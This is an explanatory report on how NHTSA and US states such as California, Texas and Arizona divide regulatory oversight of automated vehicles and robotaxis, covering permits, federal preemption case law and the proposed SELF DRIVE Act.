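# How NHTSA and State Regulators Divide Oversight of Automated Vehicles

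## Where federal authority ends and state authority begins

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the U.S. Department of Transportation, sets safety rules for vehicles and their equipment. The states license drivers, register cars, require insurance and write the traffic laws. The association of state highway officials wants to keep that division for automated vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. The association accepts that a vehicle's design, construction and performance are a federal matter, and wants states and localities to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road.

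Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Wansley and Walker Smith, 2026) reports that Waymo, the market leader, was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in early 2026. There is no federal statute on automated driving, so NHTSA and the states both oversee these cars under laws that were written for cars with human drivers.

### Software as equipment and as driver

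The old division between federal and state authority was easy to apply because a car and its driver were separate. NHTSA investigated the manufacturer if the brakes failed, and police ticketed the driver under state law for running a red light. Driving software is both part of the car and its driver, so it falls under both federal and state authority.

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the driving the software does. At Level 1, a feature controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, while a human supervises and remains the driver. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving within conditions its developer chose, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. NHTSA (2020) calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a human who is ready to take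 over. California's permit for one such system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, allows it only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no human within its conditions. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a person can.

NHTSA has treated automated driving systems as "motor vehicle equipment" since 2016. That classification brings the software under the agency's existing powers, so a driving mistake that would send a human to state traffic court can be a product defect when the software makes it. In 2022, for example, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, recalled its software because of how it made unprotected left turns.

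### NHTSA's powers, and what they leave out

Congress gave NHTSA most of its authority in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Safety Act. The agency's best-known power is to issue Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on matters such as braking distance, lighting and crash protection. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. The last requirement makes it hard to write a standard for how an ADS drives. Engineers can measure stopping distance on a test track, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car responds sensibly to a wobbling cyclist. NHTSA acknowledged in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposed rule it later withdrew, that the data, methods and metrics for such a standard did not yet exist. The agency began work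 on one in March 2026.

Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet every applicable FMVSS, and may then sell the vehicles or run them on public roads without further action from NHTSA. They may also add technology that no standard covers, provided it creates no unreasonable safety risk and keeps the vehicle compliant. A robotaxi company can therefore fit an ADS to an ordinary certified car without asking NHTSA for permission. European regulators, by contrast, check vehicles before they reach the market. In 2015, Congress also allowed manufacturers already selling certified vehicles by December of that year to test noncompliant ones on public roads, as long as they do not sell them afterwards.

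NHTSA oversees ADSs mainly through its power over defects. A manufacturer must recall and remedy any vehicle or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not it violates a standard. In the usual process, as Wansley and Walker Smith describe it, NHTSA opens an investigation, the company provides data, the two sides negotiate a remedy, and the company then declares a defect and changes its software, sometimes over the air. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have all issued recalls in recent years. The recall power is broad because it doesn't require an existing rule about how software should drive, but NHTSA uses it on vehicles that are already on the road.

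Exemptions are the exception to this pattern of acting afterwards. A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals cannot meet standards that presuppose them, so its maker has to apply to NHTSA first. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out two routes:

- Special exemptions cover seven listed purposes, among them research and demonstrations. From 2016 through 2025 NHTSA issued them for more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS, in 31 states. In 2025 it opened them to vehicles built in the United States, and Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, received the first.
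- General exemptions allow sale or commercial service, in limited numbers and for a limited time. The applicant must meet one of four statutory grounds, for example that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must take public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

Since June 2025, NHTSA has planned to attach an "operational authorization" to general exemptions for automated vehicles, with terms it can revise as the software develops. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service in one area and later win permission to expand. This looks much like a state operating permit, and it is the closest NHTSA comes to deciding how a driverless car may operate. But it would apply only to vehicles that need an exemption, and most robotaxis on the road today are modified production cars that do not need one.

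NHTSA's last power is to require information from companies. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires them to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. Before that, the agency had learned of such crashes from the press, the police or voluntary reports from companies. A 2025 amendment dropped the requirement for some minor crashes and duplicate reports. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Crash rates can't be calculated from these counts because they don't include mileage. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. One investigation, opened in May 2026, concerns Avride, an ADS developer operating in Texas, and followed crashes that raised doubts about how its system changed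 lanes and responded to vehicles and obstacles ahead (Covington, 2026).

These powers do not allow NHTSA to license human or software drivers, register vehicles, set insurance minimums, or write tickets. The agency also cannot make a manufacturer of compliant vehicles wait for approval before selling them. A state can refuse to let a vehicle drive itself on its roads, but NHTSA makes no equivalent decision for an ordinary certified car.

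### When federal law displaces state law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law because Congress wrote preemption into a statute or because the two laws conflict. They conflict when nobody could obey both, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose.

Section 30103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Relationship to other laws*, contains the statutory rule for vehicles. Under subsection (b), once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. The state may enforce that identical standard, and it may require better performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. Subsection (b) does not restrict states where no federal standard is in effect, and it applies only to state *standards* for vehicles and equipment. The Justice Department's brief to the Supreme Court in *Geier v. American Honda*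 quoted the Safety Act's original definition of a standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. A rule about who may drive does not obviously fit that definition.

Subsection (e) preserves common-law liability, the judge-made law under which injured people sue for negligence or defective design. A manufacturer that has met every federal standard can still lose such a suit. The Supreme Court has explained how the two subsections work together in three decisions.

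*Freightliner Corp. et al. v. Myrick et al* (1995) arose from crashes involving tractor-trailers without antilock brakes. The victims argued that leaving the brakes out was negligent. NHTSA had once adopted a stopping-distance standard for such trucks, but a court of appeals had suspended it, and the agency had not replaced it. The Supreme Court let the suits proceed because no federal standard was in effect for state law to differ from or obstruct. It rejected the manufacturers' argument that the absence of a federal rule was itself a federal policy of leaving the matter unregulated, because NHTSA had never made such a decision.

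In *Geier* (2000), the plaintiff claimed that Honda should have put a driver's airbag in a 1987 car. This time a federal standard was in effect, and it deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraint systems because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices to come in gradually. The Court held, five to four, that the suit could not go ahead. The clause preserving common-law liability protected the suit from preemption under subsection (b) but not from ordinary conflict preemption, and a duty to install airbags would have defeated the department's plan.

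The Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) limited that reasoning. Mazda had fitted a lap belt without a shoulder strap to a rear inner seat, as the federal standard allowed, and a passenger who wore it died. The Court held, 8–0, that the family could sue. Crowell & Moring's *Compliance with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards May Not Equal Preemption* (2011) explains that a federal standard that gives manufacturers a choice blocks a suit only if preserving that choice is a significant objective of the standard. Justice Thomas, concurring in *Williamson*, would have decided the case on subsection (e) alone.

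As long as no federal standard governs how an ADS drives, *Myrick* is the closest precedent, and it favors the states. A company could still argue that NHTSA deliberately chose to oversee automated driving through recalls and leave it otherwise unregulated. That argument is weak because NHTSA itself said companies are free to deploy these vehicles if they comply with the existing standards "and state and local laws". *Geier* and *Williamson* will matter more once a driving standard exists. If NHTSA wrote one that let developers choose among methods, courts would have to decide whether giving developers that choice was the purpose of the rule or merely a convenience.

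All three cases were suits by injured people, and subsection (e) protects only common-law liability. It does not protect a state agency's permit rule, so whether federal law preempts such a rule depends on subsection (b) and the doctrine of conflict preemption.

### Three imagined state rules

Suppose that a state adopts three rules for driverless cars.

If a state required automated vehicles to stop in a distance one-tenth shorter than the federal brake standard allows, federal law would preempt the rule. FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, is in effect and already covers stopping distance, and the state's requirement would not be identical to it. The rule would be preempted even if the state's purpose was safety or software applied the brakes. The state could adopt the federal distance and enforce it. It could also order a car with worn-out brakes off the road, since states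 regulate whether vehicles in use are roadworthy.

The second rule forbids any company to operate a vehicle without a human driver unless it holds a state permit. Federal law does not preempt this rule, because no FMVSS governs who or what may drive, and states have always decided which people may. Nor does the permit reintroduce the prior approval that Congress left out of the Safety Act. Self-certification settles whether a vehicle meets the federal standards, and meeting them has never entitled anyone to drive it on a state's roads. The permit's conditions still need separate scrutiny, because a permit available only to cars that beat the federal stopping distance would impose the first rule in another form.

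The third rule makes each ADS pass a behavior test in a mock construction zone, with lane shifts, cones and a worker holding a sign. Whether a state may require this is arguable. The state can say that the test resembles the road test every new driver takes. But NHTSA regards an ADS as equipment, and a pass mark for equipment looks like a performance standard. Even if the test is a performance standard, the objection should fail today under *Myrick* because no federal standard on the subject is in effect. The objection would be stronger if NHTSA issued a rule on driving behavior, and the outcome would then depend on how broadly a court read "same aspect of performance". If the court took the aspect to be driving competence in general, the state test would be preempted. If it read the phrase more narrowly, and NHTSA's rule covered, say, response to pedestrians but not construction zones, the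 test might survive.

### The brake proposal and the end of AV STEP

NHTSA made a similar distinction between hardware and judgment in June 2026, when it proposed to amend FMVSS 135. The standard, which dates from 1995, requires a foot pedal for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA (2019) had already listed it among the barriers to vehicles without manual controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the pedal can be a hazard in such a vehicle, because a passenger might override the ADS by accidentally stepping on it.

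Under the proposal, the requirements for manual brake controls would apply only to vehicles that a human can drive. Other vehicles would need onboard systems that apply the brakes; a vehicle that could brake only on an external signal would not comply. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but the starting point for measuring them would change. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), measurement would start when force is applied to the brake pedal or, in vehicles without one, when the electronic brake command is sent. The test would therefore begin after the software has decided to brake, so a vehicle could pass even if its ADS failed to detect a stopped truck.

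In a passage quoted by Covington, NHTSA describes whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario" as "an independent question" of ADS performance. This wording helps a state defend the construction-zone test because, by NHTSA's own account, the brake standard covers a different matter. NHTSA also takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to tell the vehicle to stop, and says it will rely on its defect authority in the near term.

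State officials object to the proposal on grounds tied to their own responsibilities. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run licensing and registration, told NHTSA in August that police and firefighters need manual brakes to control a disabled vehicle in an emergency. AAMVA (2026) asked the agency to settle how on-board braking and passenger stop controls would work together before letting manufacturers remove the pedal. It also said that anyone who operates such a vehicle remotely must hold proper driving credentials, regardless of location. If NHTSA finishes the rule as proposed, states will probably be unable to require a pedal, because FMVSS 135 would still cover brake controls and a state pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls would no longer match the federal standard. Credentials for remote operators, however, look much more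 like licensing, which states handle.

On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a program it had proposed in January 2025. Companies could have voluntarily submitted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for review by an independent assessor. NHTSA would have set terms for participation and published much of what it received. Acceptance would not have certified a system as safe, but the program would have given the agency information about ordinary ADS operations before something went wrong, which crash reports cannot provide.

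AV STEP had little support in its proposed form. Industry groups told NHTSA that the reporting burden outweighed the benefits, and the agency concluded that few companies would join. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory. Crowell & Moring report that commenters also disagreed about federal and state roles, with some asking for a uniform federal program and others for state-by-state oversight. Without AV STEP, NHTSA examines an automated vehicle in advance only when its maker needs an exemption, so any government check of other automated vehicles before their first driverless trip has to come from a state.

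## California's permits and the case for state control

California checks automated vehicles before they drive themselves in traffic. Under a 2012 law, SB 1298, a vehicle may operate in autonomous mode on public roads only as the law and the rules of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allow. The DMV adopted a thorough revision of those rules on April 28, 2026, a year after it published the first draft for comment.

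A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses charter buses and limousines, decides whether the company may carry passengers. The CPUC describes the DMV's permit as "separate and distinct" from its own.

The DMV's review is about road safety. It may refuse a testing permit if the application is incomplete, if the company has broken the statute or the rules, or if its vehicles pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Congestion, lost driving jobs and local opposition are not grounds for refusal.

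### Testing with a safety driver

A company starts with a permit to test with a trained driver behind the wheel. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to try its vehicles under controlled conditions first. Those conditions must resemble the roads, speeds and weather in which the company plans to run the vehicles, a set of limits known as the operational design domain. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages.

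Since April 2026, a company must also submit a description of its safety case. The regulation lists 14 elements, such as how the company tests for unforeseen dangers, protects its cars from cyberattack and investigates incidents. Four of them, including remote operations and dealings with first responders, apply only once the company wants its cars to drive without a human. California therefore requires the kind of document that companies could have submitted voluntarily under NHTSA's abandoned AV STEP program. The company must describe its evidence but does not have to submit all of it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, notes that the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous".

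Test drivers must have been licensed for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time. They must also have had no drunk-driving conviction for ten years and must complete the company's training. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but the company cannot take payment for the ride.

### Driverless testing

A robotaxi company must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver, spread across the operational design domain, before it applies to test without one. The company reports its collisions, system failures and hard braking, and the DMV judges the record. The regulation sets no maximum number of crashes for those miles.

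The company certifies that its system is Level 4 or 5 and designed to obey traffic law, and that the vehicles meet federal safety standards or hold an exemption. It explains how a car will stop safely if the system fails. It also notifies local authorities in writing of the roads, the hours and the number of cars, though they have no power to refuse.

Staff who drive a car remotely need a DMV permit and, like test drivers, a clean record. Remote assistants, who advise the system without steering or braking, need training and an ordinary driver's license. Police and fire departments receive a plan that explains how to approach a car, disable it, tow it and get passengers out.

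The company must apply again to make certain changes, such as entering a new area, running at different hours, adding a vehicle model or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The new application requires at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver.

### Deployment

The DMV's deployment permit allows regular use. To get it, a robotaxi company must log another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, for a total of 100,000. It must also submit a safety case again and, under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, certify that each car records at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision.

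The DMV must then give public notice and find that the company has tested enough to show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this phrase. Federal defect law uses nearly the same test, but the DMV applies it before the service starts.

### Passengers and fares

The CPUC issues its own permits, which follow the DMV's stages. A company first needs a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold. That permit alone does not authorize rides in automated vehicles, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) explained when Tesla applied for one. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out four further permits, each tied to a DMV permit.

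| Service | DMV permit required | CPUC permit | Fares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rides with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered pilot | No |
| Test rides without a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Regular service with a safety driver | Deployment | Drivered deployment | Yes |
| Regular service without a driver | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

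To get either driverless permit, a company must submit a plan to protect its passengers. During driverless test rides, it must also keep a communication link open between the passengers and its remote staff.

In February 2022, the CPUC gave Cruise and Waymo the first permits to charge fares, which covered cars with safety drivers. The CPUC also has a say in where driverless services expand. In August 2026, it allowed Waymo to expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

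### Reports, notices and emergencies

California now collects the mileage that NHTSA's crash reports leave out. Companies that test there must send the DMV the full crash reports they file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, along with monthly totals of autonomous miles. If NHTSA rescinds its order, they must keep reporting to California under the order's June 2025 terms.

They also report three kinds of events that need not involve a crash:

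- System failures that made a test driver take over.
- Immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it. The company says how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, a fire station or railroad tracks.
- Hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The threshold is a drop of about 7 miles per hour with braking at roughly half the force of gravity for half a second.

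The first item replaces California's old "disengagement" reports, which covered every time a driver switched the system off. The California DMV dropped those reports because many takeovers were routine or precautionary and revealed little about safety. The new figure should be more informative, but it depends more on the company's judgment of whether a takeover followed a real failure.

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV can then demand sensor data and video and use what it learns to act against the company's permit.

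From the same date, companies seeking driverless permits for light vehicles must certify that staff who can see the car's situation will answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send a "geofencing" message that marks an area as off limits, for instance around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### Restrictions and suspensions

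The DMV can suspend or revoke a company's permits if the company breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or runs vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk. For testing permits, it normally gives 15 days' written notice, but it must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The company can demand a hearing, but the suspension stays in force until the company has explained how it fixed the problem.

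The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's operations when a full suspension would go too far. It can limit the number of cars in an area, keep them off certain roads, limit their hours, bar them from driving in bad weather or require a human in the car. A regulator that can only suspend may hesitate to act on a moderate problem, because suspension shuts down the whole service. If cars keep stalling near a stadium on game nights, the DMV can now keep them away from the stadium while they continue to operate in the rest of the city.

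The CPUC can suspend its own permits, as it did with Cruise's. A DMV suspension also disrupts a passenger service, because every CPUC permit for automated vehicles depends on a DMV permit.

### Heavy trucks

The old rules barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. State legislators passed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 (Mishra, 2026), and the DMV began writing rules that would allow the trucks.

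Truck developers must complete 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment. They may drive up to 400,000 miles of each phase in other states. Their trucks cannot use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The rules exclude oversize loads, bulk liquids and hazardous materials that require a warning placard.

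By August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first developers approved to test autonomous trucks in California, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). On August 5, the drivers' union, Teamsters California, sued the DMV over the truck rules, alleging that the agency had bypassed laws it must follow (Teamsters California, 2026).

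### Zoox under both levels

Amazon's Zoox needs permission from both federal and state regulators because its robotaxi has no manual controls. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the first exemption for commercial service in such a vehicle. The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the magazine Reason reported. Until then, Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco under its 2025 demonstration exemption.

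The new exemption removed the federal obstacle to charging fares, but Zoox still needed a DMV deployment permit and a CPUC driverless deployment permit before it could charge anyone in California. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, an undated list, shows Zoox with the two pilot permits, which allow only free rides, and no deployment permit. The list does not include pending applications, so it does not show whether Zoox has applied.

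Zoox's San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). On November 25, Hall (2026) reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that the company had started with rides for employees in Santa Monica and would open a public waitlist later.

For a vehicle without manual controls, the DMV's deployment rules require proof that it meets the federal standards or that NHTSA has exempted it. Zoox therefore could not have obtained a California deployment permit for this vehicle without NHTSA's exemption. If the exemption runs out in 2028, Zoox will need a new one unless NHTSA has changed the standards that the vehicle fails to meet. Even with an exemption, the DMV can refuse a permit if it finds the driving unsafe, or allow the vehicle to drive only in certain places.

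### The case for state permits

States have traditionally decided which people may drive, so state officials claim the same authority over software. California DMV director Steve Gordon defended the 2026 rules as good for the industry too. In the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), he credited them with "enhancing public safety and transparency while adding additional accountability for AV manufacturers".

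States are also better placed to learn about local problems. A robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance without causing a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes, so the agency would probably not learn of the delay. California regulators would learn of it from the company's immobilization report, and perhaps sooner from the fire crew. I find this the most convincing part of the states' case because it doesn't depend on the DMV being better than NHTSA at judging software.

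The remaining argument for state control is that a state can act before anyone gets hurt. The California DMV acknowledges that "no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems". As long as none exists, there is no federal equivalent of the state's review for ordinary certified cars.

It is less clear how much protection the review gives, because the mileage thresholds cannot show that a system is safe. If serious crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 miles is about e^(−100,000*r*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is 3 per 100,000 miles. A perfect record over that distance therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only a rate worse than about one serious crash every 33,000 miles. Human drivers have fatal crashes less than one-thousandth as often. The thresholds can expose an immature system, but regulators have to rely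 on the rest of the evidence to decide whether a system is good enough to carry passengers.

### What the companies object to

The DMV's fees are small, at $3,600 for a testing application and $3,275 for deployment. The 50,000-mile thresholds are not a great burden for a well-funded company either, since 25 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days.

Paperwork and waiting are likely to be the larger burden for companies. The DMV has ten business days to tell a company whether its testing application is complete, but the regulation sets no deadline for the review that follows. Covington warns that companies may have to allow time for regulatory requirements whenever they change their operations or technology, because certain changes require more test miles and documents. The firm also notes that California's reports overlap with NHTSA's, and that some equipment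 requirements, such as the two-way voice device, may be open to a preemption challenge.

The California DMV made several concessions during the rulemaking. It dropped a proposed requirement to list every truck route after companies called it burdensome. It also kept the two-year term for testing permits, adopted SAE's definitions of remote drivers and assistants, and brought its geofencing rule back into line with the state statute after commenters said the draft went further. Some developers were satisfied, including Kodiak, whose vice president Daniel Goff praised the rules in Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* for "ensuring strong state oversight is in place".

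Commenters objected that the DMV's definition of a safety case was broader than the industry's, including the one in UL 4600, a published safety standard for automated products. Covington reports that the DMV rejected that objection.

The California DMV mostly licenses people and registers cars, so it may lack the expertise to judge a technical argument about machine-learning software. The rules allow it to consult outside experts, which helps, although commenters feared for their trade secrets and the DMV had to promise confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts. Even with expert help, reviewers must still decide what counts as enough evidence. The DMV lets each company choose and explain the standards it applied, so two applicants can submit safety cases that are hard to compare. A federal standard for automated driving would give reviewers a common measure, but it could also preempt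 part of their review.

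## Texas, Arizona and the case for one national standard

Texas and Arizona let companies run driverless cars based largely on a written statement that the vehicles meet a short list of conditions. Neither state sets a minimum number of test miles or evaluates a safety case before the first trip. Officials step in later if the vehicles prove dangerous.

### Texas

Texas passed its first law on automated vehicles in 2017. The version in Justia's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* (2023) let a vehicle drive itself "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present". The vehicle had to be capable of obeying traffic law, comply with federal law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured, but the law required no application. It also barred cities and state agencies from regulating how automated vehicles operate, so Austin could not cap the number of robotaxis on its streets.

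Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, gave Texas a larger role by requiring companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The requirement applies only to vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, and owners who use such vehicles privately are exempt. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but enforcement could not begin until 90 days after the final rules. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, that date was May 28, 2026.

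The conditions resemble those of 2017. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must comply with traffic law, have a recording device, use an ADS that complies with federal law, and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" (a safe stop) if the system fails. The company must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The trade site EVMagz describes the process as self-certification and reports that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in state records as an authorized operator on the first day of enforcement.

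Under the Texas statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Vehicle Operators* (2026), an engaged ADS is legally the vehicle's operator, and police issue any citation to the company that holds the authorization. TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization when a company's vehicles endanger the public. Anyone can look up a company's status and file a complaint, but The Dallas Express reports that the department is unlikely to act unless the driving could cause serious injury or death. A robotaxi that keeps blocking a bus lane would probably not meet that threshold, whereas in California the DMV could bar it from the street.

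### Arizona and the Uber crash

Arizona's policy began with an executive order in August 2015, when Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars and created an oversight committee, but did not require a special permit. The policy soon attracted Uber. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, which then cost $150. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, and Ducey publicly welcomed them.

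Ducey's second order, issued March 1, 2018, covered cars with nobody inside. Before running one, a company had to tell the Arizona Department of Transportation in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, would obey traffic law, and could reach a minimal risk condition.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The new requirement for a written statement did not cover the test because a safety driver was in the car. Uber had already halted its testing when Ducey ordered the transportation department on March 26 to suspend the company's testing in Arizona. A state without a permit system could therefore stop a company within days, although Ducey acted only after a death.

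The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, concluded in 2019 that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had managed its risks poorly. It also listed insufficient oversight by the Arizona transportation department as a contributing factor, and recommended that experts review companies' plans before the state allows tests. A permit would not necessarily have saved Herzberg, since California's testing rules at the time dealt mostly with driver training, insurance and reporting. Experts conducting the kind of review the board recommended might at least have asked how Uber kept its drivers attentive.

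Arizona's 2021 statute largely turned the 2018 order into law and did not create that review. Companies still file a written statement and a plan for dealing with police.

### Light state rules and federal preemption

A state's choice of light rules is a separate issue from Congress's power to forbid strict ones, though people who admire the Texas approach often want Congress to override California's. Texas and California legislators used the same authority, so a federal law strong enough to displace California's permit could also displace the authorization that Texas has just created.

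The best argument for light rules is that delay can lead to more deaths. Carney's (2026) opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* blames trial lawyers for slowing the spread of safer cars, and the same complaint applies to permits. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If an ADS would halve that rate, a permit process that replaces 100 million miles of its driving with human driving would lead to about 0.6 more deaths on average. If the ADS were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the same delay would prevent about 1.2 deaths.

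The case for light rules is therefore stronger for a company with a long record of safe driving than for a newcomer. But newcomers need road miles to build a record, and states like Texas let them collect those miles sooner, which gives other places results to learn from. In Washington, D.C., where automated vehicles still need a human driver, Councilmember Charles Allen sees a strategic advantage in moving second, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Earlier testing and the chance for others to learn from it are equally good reasons for a state to choose light rules and for Congress to let states differ.

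The case for a single national standard has to rest on the burden of differing state rules. A manufacturer wants to build one vehicle and prepare one body of evidence for fifty states. A truck that meets the rules in Texas should not need a human driver at the next state line. Small developers suffer most because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for each new application. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, raised a related problem in her February 2026 *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* on a package of auto safety bills. She complained that the car industry had bounced "from administration to administration" and that the uncertainty discouraged long-term investment. A statute would be harder for the next administration to reverse than an agency's policy.

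These arguments are more persuasive for trucks and privately owned cars, which cross state lines, than for robotaxis, which usually stay within one metropolitan area. States would also keep their own traffic laws under a national standard, so developers would still have to program for local differences.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the main bill for a national standard on February 5, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an ADS or putting one into interstate commerce before developing a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would describe the sensors, backup systems, operating conditions and hazard analysis, and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge the system safe enough.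 It would also explain how the system meets a list of "competencies", such as responding properly to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

The manufacturer would give NHTSA the safety case only on request, and nobody would have to approve it before the vehicles went into service. California's DMV, by contrast, reviews a description of the safety case before it grants a permit.

The bill would also create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. Manufacturers would report serious crashes, normally within 30 days, and their automated mileage every quarter. Researchers could use the mileage to calculate crash rates. The repository would replace NHTSA's Standing General Order for vehicles with an ADS. State agencies could see the crash data but would have to protect confidential business information.

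Two days before the first vote, Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, drafted a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the structure of Latta's bill but changes several details.

| Subject | Introduced bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must support | The ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | The ADS "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" |
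| Optional contents of the safety case | None listed | Safety management, control of software changes, monitoring in use, lessons from incidents |
| Crashes to report | Those with a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | The same, plus any crash with a police report |
| Quarterly mileage reports | End after five years | NHTSA may extend them by two years |
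| State control over vehicle operation | No general protection | Protected if "unrelated to" the design, construction or performance of an ADS or its vehicle |

The new test for the safety case looks weaker, but the difference is probably small because the Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. The optional contents are a bigger weakness because an ADS changes with every software update, and a safety case that omits how the company controls updates and monitors its fleet could soon be out of date.

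### Which state laws the bill would displace

Both versions would displace any state law that prohibits a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce an ADS for which it has developed a safety case. They would also displace any state law that requires manufacturers to report information about the crashes the repository covers.

Both would leave states in charge of traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental rules. States could enforce requirements identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue under common law.

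The substitute would fairly clearly stop California from requiring its own reports on covered crashes, though the state could still require immobilization reports when no crash occurred. Because the substitute counts every crash with a police report as covered, it would increase both the data sent to NHTSA and the data states could not collect themselves.

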